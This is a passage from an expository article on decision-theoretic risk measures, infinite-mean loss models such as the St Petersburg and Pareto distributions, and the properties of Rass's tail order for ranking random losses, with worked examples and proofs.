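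*Monotonicity and Bracketing in Games* (2025) proves that only the mean remains if additivity is also required for dependent losses. According to *Monotone additive statistics on heavy-tailed convolution semigroups* (2019), only the mean remains, up to scale, when the class includes losses with sufficiently heavy tails.

### Why no measure has every property

The table compares the four measures:

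| Property | Mean | Value at risk | Expected shortfall | Entropic measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with first-order dominance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agrees with second-order dominance | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Never penalises splitting a risk | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Doubles when the loss doubles | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Additive over independent losses | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Satisfies independence | Yes | No | No | Yes |

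Only the mean has all six properties, but it gives no weight to risk. *An axiomatic foundation for optimized certainty equivalents* (Blier-Wong, Lauzier and Van Oosten, 2026) shows that part of this conflict is unavoidable within a broad class of measures. These measures generalise Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula. The decision maker sets aside an amount m, incurs a penalty that depends on the difference between the loss and m, and chooses m to minimise the expected sum of m and the penalty. A penalty proportional to the loss in excess of m gives expected shortfall, and an exponential penalty gives the entropic measure.

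A measure agrees with first-order dominance when its penalty never falls as the loss rises. Blier-Wong and colleagues find that, among these measures, only the mean satisfies both positive homogeneity and independence. Only expected shortfall, with the worst possible loss as its limit, satisfies both positive homogeneity and prudence, and only the entropic measure and the mean satisfy independence. A company that wants to take account of risk with one of these measures must therefore give up positive homogeneity, independence or both.

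### The choice of number as a value judgement

Even after choosing a type of measure, the company still has to choose its level or parameter:

| Measure | A | B | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.55 | 1.80 | A |
| Value at risk, 50% | 1 | 2 | A |
| Value at risk, 90% | 3 | 2 | B |
| Expected shortfall, 50% | 2.10 | 2.20 | A |
| Expected shortfall, 85% | 3.00 | 2.67 | B |
| Entropic measure, s = 1 | 1.87 | 1.98 | A |
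| Entropic measure, s = 3 | 2.40 | 2.32 | B |

Every row uses the same probabilities but gives a loss of 3 a different weight relative to smaller losses, and the company has to choose that weight for itself. The axioms can narrow the choice but do not settle it. Wang and Zitikis's theorem, for example, leaves the level of expected shortfall to whoever chooses the stress event. A company that adopts 85% because a regulator or a software package uses it has accepted someone else's judgement about A and B, perhaps without noticing.

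### Does a single number discard too much?

Rass and colleagues object that the expected loss leaves out information about the distribution, and this objection applies to every measure here. For example, A's expected shortfall at 85% would still be 3.00 if the chance of a loss of 3 rose from 0.15 to 0.50.

One reply is that a decision needs only a ranking of the options at hand. We can express any total preorder of five actions by numbering them from best to worst, with equal numbers for ties. This works even for the mean-first order, which has no numerical representation on the whole triangle. Using a single number is therefore not a mistake in itself. The objection succeeds against a particular measure when that measure ties or misranks options that the decision maker has reason to distinguish. For example, a company that would go bankrupt at a loss of 3 has reason to distinguish a 0.15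 chance of that loss from a 0.50 chance.

The discarded information may also matter later. If the company's board raises the level of expected shortfall from 50% to 60%, the figure for A rises from 2.10 to 2.38 and the figure for B from 2.20 to 2.25, which reverses the decision. The new figures can't be calculated from the old ones, only from the original distributions.

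## What breaks when losses have no bound or no finite mean?

The losses from A and B never exceed 3, so every measure in the last table gives them a finite value. Many models of large losses have no upper limit, and in some of them even the mean is infinite. Dominance can still rank some pairs of such losses, but most rules that rank every pair either fail or treat them as equal.

### Infinite and undefined means

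The best-known example is the *St Petersburg game*, which Daniel Bernoulli analysed in 1738. Someone tosses a fair coin until it first lands tails, and the loss Z is 2ⁿ if this takes n tosses. Z is therefore 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each of the infinitely many possible losses contributes 2ⁿ × 1/2ⁿ = 1 to the mean, so the mean is infinite.

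The loss Z + 1 also has an infinite mean, so a company that compares expected losses cannot distinguish it from Z. First-order dominance ranks Z + 1 as worse, because it is one unit larger than Z however the coin lands.

Bernoulli's game paid out gains, and he made its value finite with a logarithmic utility function, under which each further unit of money matters less. A risk-averse person who faces losses cannot do the same. An increasing convex disutility function, unless it is constant, eventually grows at least in proportion to the loss, so the expected disutility of Z is also infinite. Second-order dominance treats Z and all other losses with an infinite mean as equal, because their expected excess over any level is infinite. It also ranks a certain loss of 1 million as better than Z, although Z costs only 2 half the time and exceeds 1 million about once in 524,000 games.

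In 2004, Harris Nover and Alan Hájek described the *Pasadena game*, whose mean is undefined. In a version for losses, the coin again determines n, but the player loses 2ⁿ/n if n is odd and gains 2ⁿ/n if n is even. The contributions to the mean are 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on, which add up to about 0.69 in this order. If we take two gains after each loss (1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 + …), the sum is half as large. Other orders can give any number, because the losses alone add up to infinity and so do the gains. A distribution specifies the outcomes and their probabilities but not the order in which to add them, so it does not determine a mean. Dominance still ranks this game as better than the same game with an entry fee of 1.

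### Why anyone uses such models

No company can lose more money than exists. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, reply that models with an infinite mean often fit the data better. The most common one is the *Pareto distribution*. If the smallest possible loss is 1, its exceedance probability at x is 1/x^α. The smaller the *tail parameter* α, the more likely are very large losses, and the mean is infinite if α is at most 1. Chen and Wang collect estimates of α from other studies:

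| Losses | Estimated tail parameter |
|---|---|
| Earthquakes | 0.6 to 1.5 |
| Wildfire suppression in Alberta | about 0.85 |
| Nuclear power accidents | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| Cyber incidents | 0.6 to 0.7 |

These estimates cannot prove that a mean is infinite, since they extend a pattern in the observed losses to losses nobody has seen. Capping the losses makes the mean finite, but the mean then depends heavily on the cap. With α = 0.65, the mean is about 358 times the smallest loss if the cap is 1 million times the smallest loss, and about 4,034 times if the cap is 1 billion times. The data rarely show where the cap should be, so a company's ranking of actions by their capped means largely reflects its guesses about the cap.

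### Which risk measures stay finite?

Freddy Delbaen proved in 2002 that no coherent risk measure, including expected shortfall, gives a finite number to every random loss on an *atomless* probability space. A space is atomless if we can split any event into two events with half its probability each, as we can when the outcome includes a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

For any given coherent measure, we can construct a loss that is too large for it. A sure loss of 1 has a number of 1. We split the certain event into two halves of equal probability. A loss of 1 in one half and a loss of 1 in the other add up to the sure loss, so by subadditivity at least one of them has a number of 1/2 or more. We keep that half, split it again, and continue. After n splits we have an event Eₙ with probability 1/2ⁿ, and a loss of 1 in that event has a number of at least 1/2ⁿ.

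Let the loss be n × 2ⁿ if Eₙ is the last of these events to happen. This loss is finite with probability one. Whenever Eₙ happens, the loss is at least n × 2ⁿ, so by monotonicity and positive homogeneity the number assigned to it is at least n × 2ⁿ × 1/2ⁿ = n. This holds for every n, so the number cannot be finite.

Delbaen's solution was to let a risk measure take the value infinity. Expected shortfall is then infinite at every level for every positive loss with an infinite mean, so it ranks all these losses equally.

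*Convex* measures are a broader class and include the entropic measure. They replace positive homogeneity and subadditivity with the condition that the number for an average of two losses is at most the average of their numbers. Damir Filipović and Gregor Svindland showed in 2012 that losses with a finite mean are the natural domain for convex measures that depend only on the distribution. Given a mild continuity condition, any such measure for bounded losses extends in exactly one way to losses with a finite mean, although its value may be infinite for some of them.

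Outside this domain, these measures stop distinguishing between losses. By convexity, the average of many independent copies of a bounded loss has a number no higher than that of a single copy. As we add copies, the average approaches the mean, so the number for the loss must be at least its mean. If a positive loss has an infinite mean, the means of its capped versions grow without limit as the cap rises. By monotonicity, the number for the uncapped loss is at least as high as the number for any capped version, so it must be infinite.

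*An unexpected stochastic dominance* (Chen, Embrechts and Wang, 2022) notes that value at risk stays finite even for losses with no bound or no finite mean, because every loss has a finite quantile at every level below 1. Delbaen's theorem does not apply to value at risk, which is not subadditive. Value at risk also ranks Z as better than Z + 1 at every level.

### When sharing a risk makes it worse

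In the warehouse example, splitting the goods raised value at risk at 95%. For independent, identically distributed Pareto losses with an infinite mean, Chen and colleagues proved that any weighted average is larger than a single loss in the sense of first-order dominance, so splitting raises value at risk at every level. *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance* (2025) traces special cases of this result back to 2002, including the case of two Pareto losses with tail parameter 1/2.

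The proof is short for two companies with tail parameter 1 that agree to share their losses equally. Each company then pays the average of the two losses. Since neither loss is below 1, the average is at least x whenever at least one of the losses is 2x − 1 or more. The probability of this is

1 − (1 − 1/(2x − 1))² = (4x − 3)/(2x − 1)².

Without sharing, a company's chance of losing at least x is 1/x. The probability above is greater than 1/x for every x above 1, because x(4x − 3) exceeds (2x − 1)² by x − 1. Sharing raises the chance of losing at least 10 from 10% to about 11.5%.

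When companies share losses, each pays more often but pays less each time. For these losses, the higher frequency outweighs the smaller payments, and the effect is stronger when α is smaller. If ten companies with α = 0.65 share their losses equally, each becomes more than twice as likely to lose more than a given, extremely large amount. The theorem also covers losses that occur only after a rare event such as an earthquake.

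When the mean is finite, the average of several losses with the same distribution cannot be strictly larger than one of them by first-order dominance. The average has the same mean as a single loss, and a strictly larger loss would have a higher mean.

For gains, the conclusion is reversed. *Diversification for infinite-mean Pareto models without risk aversion* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that spreading an investment more evenly over independent Pareto profits with an infinite mean makes the total profit stochastically larger, so diversifying benefits investors whether or not they are risk-averse.

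Real losses are capped, so their means are finite and a risk-averse company should still share them. But sharing still makes a company's loss more likely to exceed any given level up to half the cap. Suppose the two companies' losses cannot exceed 1 million. If either loss reaches the cap, the average is still greater than 500,000, so the cap does not change the chance that the average exceeds any level up to 500,000. All the benefit of sharing comes from losses above roughly half the cap, for which there are hardly any data.

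### Can disutility grow without limit?

Expected disutility is always finite if the disutility function is bounded. But a bounded function cannot be convex over an unlimited range of losses unless it is constant, so the company would have to give up risk aversion for large losses. Suppose that losing nothing has a disutility of 0, that no disutility is above 1, and that some loss L has a disutility of 0.999. The company then prefers a 99.8% chance of any larger loss to losing L for certain.

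Unbounded disutility leads to a contradiction with other principles. Paul Christiano gives a short proof in *impossibility results for unbounded utilities* (2022), which we can restate for losses. Take someone for whom an even chance of losing 0 or 3 is worse than a certain loss of 1, an even chance of losing 0 or 9 is worse than a certain loss of 3, and so on through the powers of 3. Anyone who ranks simple gambles by their means is an example. Let V be the loss with the following probabilities:

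| Loss in V | Probability | Worse gamble to put in its place |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | Even chance of 0 or 1 |
| 1 | 1/4 | Even chance of 0 or 3 |
| 3 | 1/8 | Even chance of 0 or 9 |
| 9 | 1/16 | Even chance of 0 or 27 |
| … | … | … |

Each loss in V is better than the gamble beside it, so replacing every loss with its gamble should give a result worse than V. After the replacement, half of all cases end in a loss of 0. Half of the cases that used to have a loss of 0 now have a loss of 1, so a loss of 1 has probability 1/4. Half of the cases that used to have a loss of 1 now have a loss of 3, so a loss of 3 has probability 1/8, and so on. But this is the same distribution as V, so V would have to be worse than itself.

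The proof requires unbounded disutility and a ranking that covers distributions like V and never places anything below itself. It also requires that replacing each part of a mixture with something worse makes the whole worse, even when the mixture has infinitely many parts. Russell and Isaacs (2020) call this *countable independence* in *Infinite Prospects*. The ranking does not have to be complete or transitive.

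Finitely many replacements cause no contradiction. Together, the first n replacements move a probability of 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ in V from a loss of 0 to a loss of 3ⁿ⁻¹, and the result is also worse than V by first-order dominance. As n grows, the moved probability shrinks to zero and the distribution converges to V, even though the move adds more and more to the mean.

Christiano thinks the easiest way out is to give up unbounded utilities. For those who can't, he suggests giving up on ranking probability distributions and finding another way to describe uncertainty. He thinks the problem is even worse when both gains and losses are unlimited. Consider a gain of 1 with probability 1/2, a loss of 3 with probability 1/4, a gain of 9 with probability 1/8, a loss of 27 with probability 1/16, and so on. If we pair each gain with the next loss, every pair is worse than nothing. If we instead set the first gain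 aside and pair each loss with the next gain, the first gain and every pair are better than nothing. So if a mixture of bad gambles is bad and a mixture of good ones is good, the same gamble is both worse and better than nothing.

Russell and Isaacs tentatively defend countable independence. In their argument, adapted to losses, a company must bear a St Petersburg loss but may pay 100 to exchange it for an independent one with the same distribution. The company should refuse. But suppose it first learns the size of the other loss. Whatever the size, that loss plus 100 is now a fixed amount, which the company prefers to its own loss with an infinite mean, so it will pay the fee. If it foresees this, it will pay 50 to avoid the information, although it could have received the information for free and kept its original loss.

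Russell and Isaacs also prove that a complete and transitive ranking satisfies countable independence exactly when it compares possibly infinite lists of bounded expected utilities lexicographically. The principle therefore permits the cautious rule that compares the chance of the worst loss first. They remain undecided about the principle because some unbounded preferences seem perfectly reasonable. For example, someone might prefer even a tiny chance of a longer life to a dollar, if that life is long enough.

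Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane (2009) instead question an assumption behind every stochastic order, that two losses with the same distribution are equally bad. For example, let Z be a St Petersburg loss, and toss one more coin. On heads, let X = 2 and Y = 2Z, and on tails, let X = 2Z and Y = 2. Both X and Y have the same distribution as Z, because each is 2 with probability 1/2 and otherwise twice a St Petersburg loss. But X + Y always equals 2Z + 2. If a company that owes Z twice considers X and Y as bad as Z, it will accept X in place of one Z and Y in place of the other, and will then owe 2 more whatever happens. Seidenfeld and colleagues conclude that anyone with unbounded utilities must sometimes rank two options with the same distribution differently, which no ranking of distributions can represent.

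### Cutting off the tail

The tail order ranks one loss as at least as good as another if its k-th moment is no larger for every k from some point on. This requires finite moments of every order. A Pareto loss with tail index α has an infinite k-th moment whenever k is at least α, so the tail order does not distinguish between two such losses.

When losses are unbounded, two different distributions can have the same moments even if all those moments are finite, as Bürgin notes. A standard example uses the *lognormal* distribution, which is the distribution of the exponential of a standard normal variable. Multiplying its density at x by 1 + sin(2π log x) gives a different distribution with the same moments, so both the tail order and the mean-first order tie the two.

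Rass and colleagues try to extend the tail order by *truncation*, which means replacing a distribution with its conditional distribution given that the loss is at most some cut-off. A high enough cut-off changes the distribution function as little as we like, but they show that the ranking can still depend entirely on the cut-offs. For example, take two exponential losses with means of 1 and 2. If we cut the first off at 30 and the second at 20, we remove less than 1/20,000 of the probability from either. The tail order then ranks the loss with mean 2 as better, because its high moments grow roughly like powers of 20, while those of the other loss grow roughly like powers of 30. Exchanging the cut-offs reverses the ranking.

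They therefore use the same cut-off for both losses, and prefer one loss only if the tail order prefers its truncated version at every sufficiently high cut-off. A sufficient condition concerns the densities f₁ and f₂ of the two losses. The first loss is better if there are a constant c below 1 and a level x₀ such that

f₁(x) < c · f₂(x) for every x ≥ x₀.

Truncation divides each density by the probability of a loss up to the cut-off. Both probabilities approach 1 as the cut-off rises, so, because of the gap left by c, the first truncated density is still lower everywhere from x₀ to the cut-off once the cut-off is high enough. High moments depend almost entirely on the largest losses, so differences below x₀ cannot offset this.

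The condition ranks the exponential losses as expected, because the ratio of their densities, 2 exp(−x/2), falls towards zero as x grows. It also ranks some losses with an infinite mean. For Pareto losses with tail parameters 0.7 and 0.6, the ratio also tends to zero, so the loss with parameter 0.7 is better. First-order dominance gives the same ranking, but comparing means does not, because both are infinite.

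Other pairs remain unranked. Rass and colleagues give a "Poisson-like" example with losses 2N and 2N + 1, where N has a Poisson distribution, so one loss is always even and the other always odd. When the cut-off is even, only the even loss can equal it, so the tail order prefers the odd loss, and when the cut-off is odd, the preference reverses. This alternation continues forever as the cut-off rises, so the extended order ranks neither loss above the other.

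This pair should be easy to rank, because 2N + 1 is always one unit larger than 2N. First-order dominance ranks 2N as better, and so do the untruncated moments, which are all finite and lower for 2N. The St Petersburg losses Z and Z + 1 have the same problem. At a cut-off of 16, Z can be 16 but Z + 1 can be at most 9, so the tail order ranks Z + 1 as better. At a cut-off of 17, it ranks Z as better.

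Truncation causes these reversals because it discards the cases above the cut-off, and the worse loss may have more of them. Capping, which replaces any loss above the cut-off with the cut-off itself, would avoid the reversals. If one loss first-order dominates another, it still does after both are capped at the same level.

### The Gumbel, gamma and Weibull examples

Rass and colleagues also compare three pairs of unbounded losses numerically. The losses in the first two pairs follow *Gumbel distributions*, which are common models for extreme values. In the first pair, the means are 30 and 31 and both variances are 5. The distributions are shifted copies of each other, so the one with mean 30 is already better under first-order dominance.

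In the second pair, both means are 5 and the variances are 8 and 7. Rass and colleagues calculate five moments and prefer the loss with the smaller variance. But the densities they use extend below zero, and large negative values make high odd moments negative. If we continue the calculation, the order changes at the ninth moment:

| Moment | Variance 8 | Variance 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 33 | 32 |
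| Third | 219 | 209 |
| Fourth | 1,655 | 1,518 |
| Fifth | 11,958 | 10,807 |
| Ninth | about 29 million | about 31 million |

The loss with variance 7 has lower high even moments, but the loss with variance 8 has lower high odd moments, so the original tail order does not rank either above the other. Restricting both losses to values of at least 1, as the truncation method does, restores the preference for variance 7. Every risk-averse person would prefer variance 7 even without truncation, because the two distributions have the same shape and mean and differ only in spread.

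The third pair is a more useful test because second-order dominance cannot rank it. A gamma loss and a Weibull loss have the same mean, about 9.74, and the same variance, about 0.36. The third moment is 933.26 for the gamma loss and 933.04 for the Weibull loss. Rass and colleagues write that this difference "tips the scale", which would be true of the mean-first order but not of the tail order, because the tail order does not depend on any finite number of moments. The tail order ranks the Weibull loss as better because the Weibull density falls much faster for large losses. The chance of a loss above 11 is about 0.1% for the Weibull loss and 2.1% for the gamma loss.

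## How does the tail order compare losses?

The tail order was designed for losses with an upper limit, and its ranking usually depends on the loss distributions just below that limit. Truncation causes trouble because it extends the order to other losses.

### Origin and purpose

Rass introduced the order in 2015, in a European research project on risk management for utility networks. In his model, the operator of a network chooses how to configure it, an adversary chooses how to attack it, and each combination of choices leads to a random repair cost. The operator has to compare these random costs to choose a configuration.

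Rass and colleagues want extreme losses to decide the comparison, because an organisation's natural resilience usually absorbs small disturbances. Bürgin, who gave the order its name, writes that operators of critical infrastructure want above all else to avoid high-impact risks, even very unlikely ones. Resilience is a reason to disregard small losses, but a company could also do that by comparing the expected excess of losses over its reserves. Only the stronger aim that Bürgin describes justifies a ranking in which the slightest difference in the chance of the worst loss outweighs everything else.

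### The definition

Rass and colleagues originally defined the order for losses that are at least 1, have a known distribution with bounded support, and are discrete or have a continuous density.

For two such losses, X is at least as good as Y in the tail order if there is a number K such that

E[Xᵏ] ≤ E[Yᵏ] for every k ≥ K.

K can differ from pair to pair, and the moments before the K-th don't matter. The relation is transitive. For example, if X's moments are no higher than Y's from the 5th on, and Y's are no higher than Z's from the 8th on, then X's are no higher than Z's from the 8th on.

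Bounded support keeps all moments finite, and the lower limit rules out negative losses, whose powers alternate in sign. Bürgin's example compares a guaranteed loss of −1, which is a gain, with a guaranteed loss of 0. The moments of the first are −1, 1, −1, 1, …, while those of the second are all 0, so neither sequence stays below the other. The lower limit is set at 1 only for convenience, since multiplying both losses by the same positive factor c multiplies both k-th moments by cᵏ and leaves the ranking unchanged. The condition on densities was meant to ensure that the order ranks every pair, but it is too weak.

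For positive losses, the function xᵏ is increasing, so the tail order agrees with first-order dominance. The function is also convex, so the order agrees with second-order dominance too. If X second-order dominates a different loss Y, every moment of X from the second on is strictly lower than Y's. The order also satisfies independence, for the same reason as the mean-first order.

### A and B

Dominance does not rank A against B, but the tail order does. The k-th moment of A is 0.60 + 0.25 × 2ᵏ + 0.15 × 3ᵏ, and that of B is 0.30 + 0.60 × 2ᵏ + 0.10 × 3ᵏ. The difference, A's moment minus B's, is

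0.30 − 0.35 × 2ᵏ + 0.05 × 3ᵏ.

| k | k-th moment of A | k-th moment of B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.55 | 1.80 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 2.95 | 3.60 | −0.65 |
| 3 | 6.65 | 7.80 | −1.15 |
| 4 | 16.75 | 18.00 | −1.25 |
| 5 | 45.05 | 43.80 | 1.25 |
| 6 | 125.95 | 111.60 | 14.35 |

The term with 3ᵏ is larger than the term with 2ᵏ when 1.5ᵏ is greater than 7, which first happens at k = 5. The difference is therefore positive for every k from 5 on, so B is better.

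The k-th moment is also the expected disutility of someone for whom a loss of x has disutility xᵏ. For this person, going from a loss of 2 to a loss of 3 is (3ᵏ − 2ᵏ)/(2ᵏ − 1) times as bad as going from 1 to 2. B is better when this ratio is above 6. The ratio is about 4.3 for k = 4 and 6.8 for k = 5, and it passes 6 at the same k where the order of the two moments reverses. The tail order ranks losses as the people in this family who are most averse to large losses would.

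In Part One, Rass describes the order differently, as ranking losses by mean, then by variance if the means are equal, and then by third moment, with lower values better. This instead describes the mean-first order, which ranks A as better.

### Losses from a finite list

When two actions have losses from the same finite list, Rass and colleagues show that the tail order first compares their probabilities of the worst loss. If these are equal, it compares their probabilities of the second worst, and so on down the list. The action with the lower probability at the first difference is better, so the comparison doesn't require calculating moments.

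To see why, let c₁ be the worst loss on the list, c₂ the next worst and so on. Let pᵢ and qᵢ be the probabilities that X and Y give to cᵢ. The difference between the k-th moments is

(p₁ − q₁)c₁ᵏ + (p₂ − q₂)c₂ᵏ + …

If we divide this by c₁ᵏ, the first term becomes p₁ − q₁ and all the others shrink towards zero as k grows, because c₂/c₁ and the later ratios are below 1. So if p₁ and q₁ differ, the whole sum has the same sign as p₁ − q₁ once k is large enough. If they are equal, the first term vanishes and the same argument applies to c₂.

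On any finite list of losses, the tail order is thus a lexicographic total order. For losses of 1, 2 and 3, it is the cautious rule that compares the chance of a loss of 3 first. Like every total order of the triangle of distributions on these losses, it is not continuous.

This form of the order uses only the ranking of the losses on the list, not their sizes. That is useful when a company rates its risks as "low", "medium" or "high", which Rass and colleagues say is common in IT risk management. People often number such categories and calculate a mean, although the numbers are arbitrary. If the categories are numbered 1, 2 and 3, as in the example, A has the lower mean. If they are numbered 1, 2 and 10, B has the lower mean, at 2.5 compared with 2.6 for A. The tail order ranks B as better under both numberings.

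Exponential disutility gives the same ranking. For losses from a finite list, X is better than Y in the tail order exactly when exp(sX) has a lower expected value than exp(sY) for every sufficiently large s, because the worst loss also dominates these expected values. The mean-first order corresponds to very small s, so the two orders represent opposite extremes of risk aversion. As with the entropic measure, adding the same independent loss from another finite list to both options cannot change their ranking.

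### Losses with a density

A loss with a density has no worst category to start from, so the comparison depends on an interval just below the upper limit. Bürgin and colleagues prove that, when both densities are continuous, X is better than Y if, from some level x₀ up, the density of X is never higher than that of Y and is somewhere lower.

The proof is easiest with exceedance probabilities, which are areas under the density. Under the stated condition, X is no more likely than Y to exceed any level from x₀ up, and strictly less likely to exceed x₀ itself. The k-th moment of a positive loss is the area under the curve

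k xᵏ⁻¹ × P(X > x)

for x from 0 up. We can therefore compare moments by comparing exceedance probabilities.

An exceedance probability changes very little when the level rises very slightly. The advantage that X has at x₀ therefore remains at least some positive number ε up to a slightly higher level x₁. Between x₁ and the upper limit, X is never at a disadvantage. Below x₀ it may be, but the disadvantage is at most 1 because it is a difference between two probabilities. Adding up the areas gives

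E[Yᵏ] − E[Xᵏ] ≥ ε(x₁ᵏ − x₀ᵏ) − x₀ᵏ = εx₁ᵏ − (1 + ε)x₀ᵏ.

Since x₁ is greater than x₀, the right side is positive for every sufficiently large k, so X is better.

The proof uses only what the densities imply about exceedance probabilities, so it works for discrete losses and for comparing a discrete loss with a continuous one. It also shows that a loss with a lower upper limit is always better, however unlikely the other loss is to exceed that limit.

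Three repair costs between 1 and 3 illustrate how far this ranking can depart from the mean:

| Cost | Density f(x) for x from 1 to 3 | Mean | f(3) | −f′(3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1/2 | 2.00 | 0.5 | 0 |
| G | (3/4)(x − 1)²(3 − x) | 2.20 | 0 | 3 |
| H | (21/32)(x − 1)⁵(3 − x)² | 2.33 | 0 | 0 |

D has the lowest mean, but the tail order ranks it last because its density is still 0.5 at the upper limit, where the densities of G and H fall to zero. The tail order ranks H first, although H has the highest mean, because its density falls to zero faster than G's. The ranking of D and G by their kth moments reverses at k = 9.

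Rass and colleagues summarise the order as making extreme events less likely under the preferred loss. They recommend calculating the level above which this is true, which is the last point where the two exceedance curves cross. For D and G, that level is about 2.54. Each has a 23% chance of exceeding it, so "extreme" losses in this comparison are not rare. In a later version of Part One, Rass proves that such a level exists if the two densities differ at the upper limit. Without a condition of this kind, the claim about extreme events can be false.

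### The derivative test

Densities that are equal at the upper limit may differ just below it. Rass (2015), in *On Game-Theoretic Risk Management (Part Two)*, therefore compares their derivatives as well. Let b be the common upper limit of two losses whose densities are smooth up to b. For each density f, we write down the list

f(b), −f′(b), f″(b), −f‴(b), …

and compare the two lists lexicographically. The loss with the lower number at the first difference is better.

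The signs alternate because the test looks from b towards smaller losses. At a short distance h below b, the density is approximately

f(b) − f′(b)h + f″(b)h²/2 − f‴(b)h³/6 + …

When h is small enough, the first term in which two densities differ outweighs the later ones. One density is then lower throughout a short interval ending at b, and the loss with that density is better in the tail order. In the table, the values at 3 are enough to rank G and H above D. G and H are both 0 there, so we compare their next entries. H is better because its entry is 0 and G's is 3.

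Rass also states a converse, that the test decides every pair of different smooth densities. He argues that equal derivatives give equal Taylor series, which in turn give equal functions. The second step requires the densities to be *analytic*, meaning that near every point they equal their Taylor series, and smoothness does not guarantee this. For example, the function exp(−1/(3 − x)) is positive below 3, but it and all its derivatives tend to zero as x approaches 3. Adding a small multiple of it to a density and removing the same amount of probability far from 3 changes the loss without changing the list, so the test cannot distinguish the two losses. The tail order still can, because the new density is higher just below 3.

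To apply the test to data, Rass and colleagues first estimate a density by placing a small bell-shaped curve on each observation and averaging the curves. The estimate has derivatives of every order, but in many of their experiments the value at the upper limit was enough to decide the comparison. If the curves have limited width instead, the estimated density ends a fixed distance above the largest observation, and the loss whose estimate ends lower is better. The largest observation for each action can then decide the ranking, however many simulations the company has run.

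### A certain loss against a random one

Some losses, such as a fixed fine, are known in advance. If a loss is known to be a, its k-th moment is aᵏ, which we can compare with the k-th moment of a random loss Y whose upper limit is b.

If a is below b, we choose a level c between them. Y exceeds c with some positive probability p, so its k-th moment is at least p × cᵏ. However small p is, this bound is greater than aᵏ once k is large enough, so the certain loss is better. If a is at least b, Y never exceeds a and is usually less, so Y is better.

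Suppose a company must choose between the certain infection of 19 nodes and a gamble in which malware infects 20 nodes with a 0.1% chance and one node with a 99.9% chance. The tail order ranks the certain infection as better, although the gamble has the larger k-th moment only from k = 135 on, when 0.001 × 20ᵏ first exceeds 19ᵏ.

A random loss with upper limit b is therefore better than a certain loss of b but worse than every smaller certain loss. No certain loss is exactly as bad as the random one, so the tail order, unlike the entropic measure, gives it no certainty equivalent.

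### Moment sequences as hyperreal numbers

Rass originally justified the order with hyperreal numbers. A hyperreal number is an infinite sequence of real numbers, but two sequences count as the same number if they agree at almost all positions. A free ultrafilter specifies which sets of positions count as almost all. Four rules apply:

- No finite set counts.
- If a set counts, so does every set that contains it.
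- If two sets count, so does the set of positions they have in common.
- Of any set and its complement, exactly one counts.

Addition and multiplication work position by position. One hyperreal number is smaller than another if its sequence is smaller at almost all positions. The fourth rule makes any two hyperreal numbers comparable.

Each loss corresponds to the hyperreal number given by its sequence of moments. For A, the sequence is 1.55, 2.95, 6.65, 16.75, 45.05 and so on. A's number is larger than B's because A's moments are smaller only at the first four positions, and finitely many positions never affect the comparison under a free ultrafilter. In general, if the moments of X are no higher than those of Y from some point on, X's number is at most Y's under every free ultrafilter.

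If the moments of X and Y are not eventually ordered, the ranking depends on the choice of ultrafilter. X's moments are then lower than Y's at infinitely many positions and higher at infinitely many others. Any infinite set of positions counts as almost all positions under some free ultrafilter, because it shares infinitely many positions with every set that omits only finitely many. One ultrafilter therefore ranks X as better, and another ranks Y as better. The ranking is the same under every free ultrafilter exactly when the moments are eventually ordered, and then the definition of the tail order already gives the answer without hyperreal numbers.

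The hyperreal numbers make mixtures easy to handle, because the number for a mixture is the weighted average of the numbers for its parts. Rass therefore uses them for games in which players choose their actions at random. But adding two of these numbers does not correspond to adding two losses. A sure loss of 1 has the sequence 1, 1, 1, …, and a sure loss of 2 has the sequence 2, 4, 8, …. Their sum is 3, 5, 9, …, but a sure loss of 3 has the sequence 3, 9, 27, ….

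Another mistake, which Rass and colleagues warn against, is to represent a guaranteed loss by a constant sequence, as mathematicians usually do with real numbers. A guaranteed loss of 1,000 would then become 1,000, 1,000, 1,000, … and rank as better than A, whose moments eventually exceed 1,000. The correct sequence contains the powers of 1,000.

### Can two different losses tie?

The tail order ignores any finite number of moments, but it still ties two bounded losses with a positive lower limit only if they have the same distribution. It is therefore a partial order on these losses. Rass and colleagues write that a tie does not make two distributions identical, and Bürgin left the question open in 2020, but Bürgin and colleagues later proved the result for these losses.

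The reason is that high powers alone can approximate every continuous function on such a range. Suppose the moments of X and Y agree from the K-th on, and let h be any continuous function. Since x is never zero, h(x)/xᴷ is also continuous. If a polynomial p(x) approximates h(x)/xᴷ, then xᴷp(x) approximates h(x) using only powers from the K-th up. X and Y therefore have the same distribution, by the argument already given for bounded losses with all moments equal.

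Bürgin and colleagues use a more general result, the *Müntz–Szász theorem*. It concerns an increasing list of whole numbers n₁, n₂, n₃, … and an interval of positive numbers. Combinations of a constant and the powers of x with these exponents can approximate every continuous function on the interval exactly when

1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + 1/n₃ + … = ∞.

The sum of the reciprocals is infinite for all whole numbers from K up, and also for every thousandth whole number. Two bounded positive losses that agree in every thousandth moment therefore have the same distribution. For the square numbers, the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … is finite, and two losses with different distributions can agree in all the square-numbered moments.

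Such agreement is a problem for the hyperreal numbers because, if two different losses have equal moments at infinitely many positions, some free ultrafilter contains the set of those positions, and both losses then get the same number. Bürgin and colleagues avoid this by using only ultrafilters that contain no set of positions whose reciprocals have a finite sum. If two losses have the same number under such an ultrafilter, their moments agree on a set of positions whose reciprocals have an infinite sum, so by the theorem their distributions are the same.

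Each of these ultrafilters gives a total order of all bounded losses with a positive lower limit. This order agrees with the tail order on every pair the tail order ranks, and it ranks all the remaining pairs too. But different ultrafilters can rank a remaining pair in opposite ways. A company could not apply such an order to every pair, because the proof that free ultrafilters exist does not construct one.

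## Where did the claim that the tail order is total fail, and what repairs it?

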